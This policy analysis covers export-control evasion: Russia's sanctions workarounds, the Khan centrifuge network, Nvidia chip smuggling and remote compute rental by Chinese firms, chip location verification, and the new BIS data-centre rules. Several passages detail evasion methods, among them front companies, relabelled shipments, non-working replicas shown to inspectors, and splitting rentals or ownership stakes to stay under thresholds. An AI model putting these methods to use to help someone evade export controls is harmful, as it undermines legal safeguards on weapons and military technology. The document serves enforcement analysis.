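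*Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) instead describes the 9% as the markup Russia pays on goods from other countries. That is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that, across 14 supplying countries, the average price of controlled goods rose by 75% while the price of other goods stayed the same. Turkish sellers raised prices for sanctioned goods by 25–55% compared with other exports.

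A rise in the value of trade can hide a fall in quantity. In 2024 Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the average price roughly doubled.

The KSE Institute's figure is much higher. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that in 2025 Russia paid about 300% more for priority goods from China than China's other customers did. Yet its premium over the world price, across all suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war. The figures differ partly because they use different benchmarks. If China sells a part to most customers for $10 and to Russia for $40, while the average world price is $30, Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Non-Chinese suppliers' low prices for some electronics also reduce the overall premium.

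Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities, so sanctions didn't cause the whole 300%. The Bank of Finland's figures better show the effect of sanctions because they measure the change since then.

Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the value per kilogram of sanctioned imports through 2023. They suggest that buyers may have switched to cheaper or lower-quality versions, in which case evasion left them with worse equipment. Most of the other evidence points to higher prices. Chupilkin and colleagues found a substantial increase in value per unit, and GAO reports that Russia was paying more than twice as much for microelectronics as before the invasion.

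### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions (penalties for third-country firms that deal with a sanctioned party). According to Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024), a bank could be at risk for handling a payment connected with Russia's military industry even if the whole transaction took place outside the United States. Indirect help to a customer could be enough to put the bank at risk. OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, judged that such penalties would be highly damaging to China's most international banks.

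Chinese banks reacted within months. By spring 2024, the three large state banks were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms, according to media reports summarised in *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Banks also wanted extensive documents for other payments, which caused long delays. Chinese exports of electrical machinery and equipment to Russia fell from an average of $1.9 billion a month in late 2023 to $1 billion in March 2024 (Re: Russia, 2024). Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024) reports that Turkish exports to Russia were 28.3% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier.

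Lawful trade suffered too. Russian businesspeople complained of payment problems with all kinds of goods, including unsanctioned ones. Banks usually can't tell what is being shipped, so their safest response is to turn away a whole class of customers.

The effect on total trade lasted about half a year. Re: Russia's *Cars, Intermediaries, and Defectors* (2024) reports that Russian imports fell by about 10% in the first half of 2024 and returned to the previous year's level in the third quarter. By then, sources in banks and law firms estimated that payment agents handled 70–80% of payments between Russia and China. A Russian importer pays the agent in roubles, and the agent pays the Chinese supplier from an account abroad, so no money has to cross the Russian border. The money in that account probably comes from Russian exporters who earned it abroad and did not bring it home. One agent advertised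 a fee of 4–5%.

The recovery was probably weaker than the totals suggest. The rouble's exchange rate also affected imports, and in September dealers rushed to import Chinese cars before a tax increase. Turkish sales in the third quarter were still about 12% lower than a year earlier. But BOFIT's *Weekly Review 32/2025* (2025) concluded that by August 2025 Chinese and Russian firms had generally found other ways to pay.

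Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the Chinese premium after the order, though Chinese sellers might have demanded higher prices if it had made them much more cautious. A fee of a few per cent is small compared with what Russian buyers were already paying.

The threat had a sharper effect in India. In 2023 Russia typically imported $1 million to $10 million a month of Indian electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras from the priority list. In July 2024 the US deputy treasury secretary reportedly warned India's banking association. These imports were $137 million in August and fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues treat the drop as evidence of how powerful secondary sanctions can be, though they think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also contributed.

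CSIS is more sceptical, because a new route usually opened when one closed, and the declines only loosely matched particular American penalties. Thailand's exports of priority goods to Russia, for example, reached a record $32 million in February 2025. That was less than a quarter of the Indian peak, so the Thai route could have replaced at most a small part of the lost Indian trade.

The threat of sanctions can reduce trade even if the sanctions are never imposed. A companion paper by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) estimates that the prospect of further sanctions reduced Russia's imports in 2022 and 2023 by the equivalent of about a month and a half of imports. Some of the lost imports were goods that no country later sanctioned.

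### Mislabelled and unrecorded goods

Customs codes are reliable only if exporters declare their goods honestly. The EU banned exports to Russia of X-ray machines for non-medical uses but not of those for dentists, so a dishonest exporter could declare a banned machine as a dental one. Chupilkin and colleagues tested for this by checking whether exports of permitted goods closely resembling the banned ones had jumped. They found a slight increase and no sign that mislabelling was important overall, but they could not separate false declarations from real demand for the permitted goods.

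Other goods leave no usable record. Statistics on trade inside Russia's customs union are incomplete, and the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's priority imports in 2023, doesn't publish product-level figures. Hong Kong and Turkey do publish them, but both import so much from the West that researchers can't tell which of those imports go on to Russia.

The records are also becoming less complete. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025 leave out 180 categories of high-tech goods that they used to include. Researchers now rely mainly on what other countries report sending to Russia, and Risinger and colleagues warn that this undercounts evasion. The undercount tends to make the sanctions look more successful than they are.

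Even complete trade records would contain little information about the quality of the goods. A single customs code covers processors and controllers of every kind, from a cheap chip for a washing machine to one that guides a missile. If Russia replaced 1,000 advanced processors with simpler ones of the same total value, trade would appear to have fully recovered.

### The Khan network

Trade statistics would have been even less useful against Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which needed to move only a few containers at a time. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. He first used foreign suppliers for Pakistan's nuclear programme, and from the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

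Libya wanted about 10,000 centrifuges. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ordered precision parts from a Malaysian engineering firm, which sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The firm said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. That was at least possible, since someone who makes only a metal tube or ring can't tell from the part what it is for. Workshops in Turkey and South Africa made other equipment. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on exports of such goods until 2010.

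American and British intelligence agencies followed the network for years, and the CIA had informants inside it. In October 2003 they learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying parts from Dubai to Libya. The owner agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts in containers listed as "used machine parts". The officials missed one container, which reached Libya the following March.

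Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over equipment and documents that identified more of the suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. His network had been selling abroad for more than 15 years before informants and a customer's change of policy exposed it.

Libya never had a working enrichment plant of the size it had ordered. It received many centrifuge parts but lacked others, including most of the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes at the centre of the machines. One missing component can make the many parts that do arrive useless.

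### Items that must be shipped one by one

A buyer who needs a few items will probably get them, as Western components in Russian missiles show, but buying thousands is harder because the supply has to continue after banks and officials notice the first route. Buyers of diverted AI chips often need thousands. If a developer wanted 10,000 chips and got 27% fewer, the average shortfall in Russia's sanctioned imports, it would have 7,300, and a training run that kept all the chips busy would take about 37% longer. If supply were unlimited but the price were 72% higher, the budget for 10,000 chips would buy about 5,800.

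The Russian averages may not apply to AI chips, because much depends on whether another producer makes a substitute. Russia replaced many Western products with Chinese ones, and it increased its imports of machine tools, though at nearly four times the price that China's other customers paid. A government that wants to restrict a product with substitutes needs the other main producers to join in, or the buyer will change suppliers. Where there is no good substitute, the buyer depends on intermediaries for the original, so enforcement against them can be more effective. Officials then have to keep finding and closing new routes, because traders supplying Russia needed only one to four months to open them.

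## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

Russia replaced many Western parts with Chinese ones, but a Chinese AI developer has no domestic supplier on the scale of Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A developer that needs more than Huawei can supply has to get Nvidia chips into China or use them abroad.

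Training a leading model takes a lot of chips. The threshold for the abandoned US control on weights was 10^26 training operations. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 1,000 H100s about eight years, or 25,000 of them about four months.

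Someone with a stolen copy of a finished model does not need to train it but still needs chips to run it, so chip controls can limit a barred user even after controls on the model's weights have failed.

### From the seller to China

Nvidia sells some chips directly to large customers. Others go through server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, a few big distributors and many small resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a later resale only if they know the reseller intends to divert the chips, though the law doesn't let them ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American prosecutors have to get them extradited.

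In the American cases, a diversion often starts with a front company that exists to look like a plausible buyer. Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to an indictment that the Justice Department announced in November 2025. The company's two owners and an associate allegedly found customers in China before ordering Nvidia chips through Janford and another American company, Fortune (2025) reports. They allegedly shipped the chips through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two of four alleged exports delivered 400 A100s, an older and weaker model.

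In another case, Alan Hao Hsu, of Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other people in the same crackdown. The complaint describes intermediaries who told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. PC Gamer's *The US just allowed China to get Nvidia H200 chips* reports that the chips were then relabelled with the name of a fake company and listed in the paperwork as generic computer parts. The false labels and paperwork were meant to get the chips past customs.

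The announced value of a smuggling case can be much larger than the value of the chips that arrived. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case as having reached China, based on the plea deal. At roughly $25,000 each, they would be worth about $44 million.

In the largest case, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. One of them is a fugitive, according to The Washington Times (2026). TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that a company that passed the servers on had bought $2.5 billion worth. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas that didn't work, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to Avellar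 and Grunewald. The indictment identifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the others went there too.

Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, but lying to a supplier is a crime there. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would receive servers. Epoch AI's list of cases has two entries for this affair, which together cover servers worth $390 million containing about 15,600 H100s. A country with no matching export rule can therefore still prosecute an intermediary if somebody lied there and the police are willing to investigate.

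Sellers stop some smuggling attempts. Three people allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which contained restricted chips. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the scheme's failure showed that its checks work. They worked in that case, but one failed scheme is little evidence of how many other orders got past them.

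### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by multiplying the number of vendors there by the number of chips each might sell. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would account for about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training models (range 1–40%) and 6% of what it acquired for running them (range 1–30%).

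Epoch AI extended this estimate to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. H100-equivalents adjust for speed, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as more than one H100.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much computing power had been diverted. One started with the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central guess was that the public record captures about a quarter of all diversion. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

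The other method used evidence from the Chinese side of the trade, as CNAS had done. Vendors have to advertise to find customers, and selling the chips is legal in China, so reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by their likely sales and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. The combined figure averages random draws from both methods' distributions, with more weight on the first.

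Epoch AI also estimated that the alleged smuggling equals about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made domestically, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. If another 660,000 were smuggled, they would make up about 35% of the total. At the ends of the range, the share would be about 19% or 57%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of 2.8 million, partly because it includes computing power that Chinese firms use remotely. The 660,000 would be about 24% of that total.

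Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Singapore company Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the alleged total. The model treats both numbers as uncertain, but no court had established either when Epoch AI published its estimate. The detection rate is largely a guess, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If half of all diversion appeared in the public record instead of a quarter, the first method's median would fall to roughly 265,000.

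In September 2026 Epoch AI made a separate check by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the trade in servers between the two countries, much as economists had done with exports to Kazakhstan. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of value to computing power in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, since servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear as Malaysian in China's records but not in Malaysia's. Still, the customs data make it harder to dismiss the possibility that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled.

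### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia's inspections of its sites had found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's entry is based on the difference of 50,000, which doesn't show where the other processors went. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

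The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. When the two departments confirmed this in November 2026, they announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November. The company denies wrongdoing.

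The "no sell" list may not have stopped the supply. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given permission.

Journalists have also found Nvidia equipment in China through loan documents. According to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), Reuters reviewed records in which companies linked to Alice Huang used up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million as collateral. The records do not establish that the servers contained prohibited chips. One filing lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or nearly 10^15 operations a second each. That speed roughly matches the H100, but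 also the H800, a version of it that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023.

Bloomberg's evidence is more specific. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a serial number in a loan filing from November 2026 matched a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Sending it to China legally would have required a US licence. Nobody has shown how it got there or that Megaspeed supplied it.

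Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, and returned 11 days later after the White House intervened. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about smuggling, though a person familiar with the matter said investigators did not regard the company as a target.

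In October, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant next to the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his written statement, Huang (2026) maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, which leaves open how hard Nvidia had looked for diversion. The company has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export control.

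### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. It signs a contract with a data centre in, say, Malaysia, sends in its training data and trains the model remotely. It can then copy the finished weights back to China in a matter of hours.

The training data can take longer to send. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, would fill 60 terabytes and take five or six days at one gigabit per second. A large collection of video could take months. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre there, and the engineers planned to train a model and take the results home. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would have held about 2,400. That is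 enough to train a useful model, but if the chips were H100s, they would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations.

Larger customers have long-term arrangements. UA.News, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba is Megaspeed's biggest customer and lent it money through subsidiaries in June 2024. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, citing the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers, is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant.

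Before BIS issued its rule on data centres abroad in November 2026, lawyers and researchers widely treated renting computing power abroad as lawful. The chips went to a country where the host could legally have them, and the ultimate-parent test applied to the company that bought them, not to its tenants. BIS had also said for years that using a computer remotely was not in itself an export. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that renting abroad was generally permitted, subject to sanctions checks and end-use restrictions. In May 2025 BIS had warned that one of those restrictions could apply if a supplier knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

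*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, notes that Chinese customers faced no caps on how much computing power they could rent, even on the newer Blackwell chips, and that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to them.

Legality therefore depended on who ultimately owned the host, so American officials have examined Megaspeed's ownership as well as looking for missing chips. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

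### Comparing the two routes

Nobody knows whether smuggling or renting abroad supplies more computing power. ChinaTalk lists remote access among the largest sources of China's supply, ahead of smuggling, but the amount is hard to check when cloud companies keep it private. Lawful renting is recorded mostly in private contracts, so it leaves less public evidence than smuggling, which has left indictments, advertisements and gaps in customs data.

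For a single project, renting chips abroad is cheaper than buying smuggled ones. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, though one broker charged $230 million for chips that would have cost $180 million, a markup of only 28%. At illustrative prices of $25,000 to buy an H100 and $2 an hour to rent one, a four-month training run costs about $5,800 per chip in rent. Someone who bought the chip at the normal price would break even after 17 months of constant use, before paying for electricity. At 1.5 to 2 times that price, breaking even would take between 26 and 34 months. Smuggling makes more sense for a company that will use the chips constantly for years, or one that can't let its data leave China.

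If a host has chips available, a customer can start using them within days. A new data centre takes much longer, as A201 shows. Smugglers can also be quick. The Super Micro indictment dates the first diversions of B200s to April 2025, only months after Nvidia began delivering Blackwell chips in large numbers.

Smuggling and renting differ most in who keeps control of the chips. A smuggled chip keeps working after the police arrest the person who sold it, and officials can only make more chips harder to get. A rented chip stays with a host that the United States can pressure, for example by stopping further sales to it. The host can cut off a tenant in the middle of a training run, but it can't recall weights the tenant has already taken home, and the tenant may find another host.

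### Checking where a chip is

Regulators have several ways to check whether a chip is still in the country that was supposed to receive it. An inspector can visit and compare serial numbers with the seller's records, without looking at every chip. If 37% of a company's chips were missing, as appears to be the case at Megaspeed, an inspector who asked to see ten chosen at random would find at least one missing about 99% of the time. The difficulty is making sure that the chips on display are real. After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels. They also suggest asking a customer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice.

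Inspections are expensive, so many proposals use timing to check where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it should be able to produce. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time puts the chip at most 100 km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, or within 750 km if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

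A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in China, or in Malaysia on a busy network. Someone can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting its secret key and using the key in a computer near the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance implied by each response time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how to combine these distances, and suggests that chips near the border of a restricted country may need extra checks. For example, a chip in Hong Kong would be hard to tell from one in Shenzhen.

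Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but there seem to be no published measurements of its accuracy across many working data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it relatively imprecise, while Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. Both assessments can be right, because distinguishing Malaysia from mainland China doesn't require much precision. The method cannot locate a chip that is still in its box, so a chip smuggled before installation would show up only as a failure to respond.

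*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called a proposed tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

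Another objection, made by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, is that any feature that reports on a chip could give hackers a way in. The center adds that users can easily fake some kinds of location data. That second point is strongest for systems in which a chip simply reports where it is, and weaker for those that infer its location from timing. Supporters reply that the bill rules out the most dangerous features. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill does not require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or any other mechanism that would impair the chip's operation. That reduces the security risk, but it also means that officials who found a diverted chip in Shanghai could not turn it off.

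The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, either a timing check or periodic inspections would meet this requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package.

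On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates where the chips are from server data and communication delays. It covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses to cooperate.

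The requirement should make it harder for a real cloud company to lose 50,000 chips without anyone noticing. It would not apply to a front company like Janford, which was in Florida and did not claim to be a cloud company. No location check can detect a rental, because a chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a customer in Shanghai is still at its declared location. Finding that customer requires the host to know who is renting its chips.

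## Extending the law to intermediaries and host countries

A Malaysian data centre may rent its chips to a Singapore company that works for a developer in Shanghai, and the American firm that sold the chips may know nothing about either customer. US officials have tried to control such arrangements by extending their rules to the buyer's owners and the host's customers, and by pressing the countries where the hosts operate. The most important of these rules took effect only in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

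### Who owns the buyer

The ultimate-parent test for advanced chips dates from 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the requirement still applied, as described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). An exporter who had assumed the requirement had lapsed could have broken the law without knowing it.

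That test covers every Chinese company but only a narrow class of goods. BIS's affiliates rule, issued in September 2025, applies to a much wider range of goods, though only for companies owned by blacklisted ones. Before that rule, a company on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, could set up an unlisted subsidiary to buy the goods.

The affiliates rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds their stakes together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another is covered. The restrictions also pass down ownership chains. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, they apply to both firms, even though the listed company's indirect share of B is only a quarter. But if the listed company holds 49% of A and appoints its board,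 neither firm is automatically covered. A listed owner with exactly half could therefore escape automatic coverage by selling a 1% stake to a friendly investor. BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign, so a careful exporter would still investigate the firm.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year, and in exchange China suspended export restrictions on rare earths, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension by two months to match the extension of the wider trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text has not changed, so it will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. Listed companies have had more than a year to rearrange their shareholdings.

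In the meantime, Commerce has to name companies one by one. On 23 November 2026, it blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

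### Who uses the chips

Ownership tests don't cover a Chinese company that rents chips from a host with no Chinese owner. BIS addressed this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in or owned from Macau or a D:5 country.

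BIS rates a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a data centre crosses the threshold with 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. Four racks of GB300s are also enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice the threshold amount a year without a licence.

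A threshold equivalent to 757 H100s is low enough to cover the larger rentals. The 300 servers that Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in early 2025 would have been more than three times the threshold if they held H100s. Under the earlier assumptions about training speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in about five months.

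A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of ten hosts. BIS therefore adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share work over a network as a single pool. To train one large model on all 7,000 chips, the customer would have to connect the sites, which could make them linked. Running a finished model doesn't require connecting the sites, because each can answer requests with its own copy. Ten unrelated hosts could probably do that without crossing the threshold, and each might not know about the others.

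BIS expects the supplier to obtain the results of the host's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the host refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. A 49% owner who appoints the board would count as controlling the customer, so including control closes a gap in the affiliates rule.

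The threshold also covers intermediaries, so a Singapore start-up with no Chinese shareholders counts towards it if the start-up uses rented chips to train a model for a Shanghai company. Holland & Knight points out that BIS also included customers that provide models to such companies, which means suppliers have more to check. A host might know its direct customer well but have no way of seeing who receives the finished model.

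The duties continue after delivery. If a host buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, although the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the licence requirement applies even if the host took no part in the original export.

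Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to several countries regardless of who will use them. The table combines these requirements with the review policies described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Destination or use | Main exception | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | None comparable | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some weaker chips for China and Macau |
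| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Transactions involving only preapproved parties | Presumption of approval |
| Foreign data centres above the threshold | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, if the supplier reports it | Case by case |

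The recommender exception covers software that ranks or suggests products and content, such as videos in a social media feed, but not anything that generates text, images or code. A Chinese social media company could therefore keep renting chips for its recommendations, but the host would have to make sure the company did not also use them to train a chatbot.

More surprisingly, the new rule omits data centres inside the United States. National Law Review notes that a chip in Virginia has not been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents it. American officials could at least inspect such a site or subpoena its records more easily than one in Malaysia.

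Hosts that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant" in this passage, though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume it includes anything above 12 million units. A host that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", so the main threat is to its supply of new chips. That threat is much weaker for a company that already has all the chips it needs than for one that wants to expand.

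### Whether earlier rentals broke the law

BIS also asserted that some rentals before November 2026 were unlawful. The 2023 requirement covered exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always included a sale to a third-country host if a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves.

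The wording allows this reading. If a Malaysian host orders 5,000 chips to fulfil a contract with one Chinese developer, it is natural to say that the host bought them for that developer. But two of BIS's earlier statements are evidence against this reading: its old advice on renting out computing capacity, which WilmerHale quotes, and its May 2025 warning about military uses, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. It would have been odd for BIS to treat such rentals merely as a warning sign if most large ones already required a licence.

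Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions "contestable", and a company that had relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument that it lacked fair warning. BIS seems to have a stronger case where the host bought chips for one particular Chinese customer than where several customers happened to rent them later. Many hosts may also fall below the 50% threshold. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

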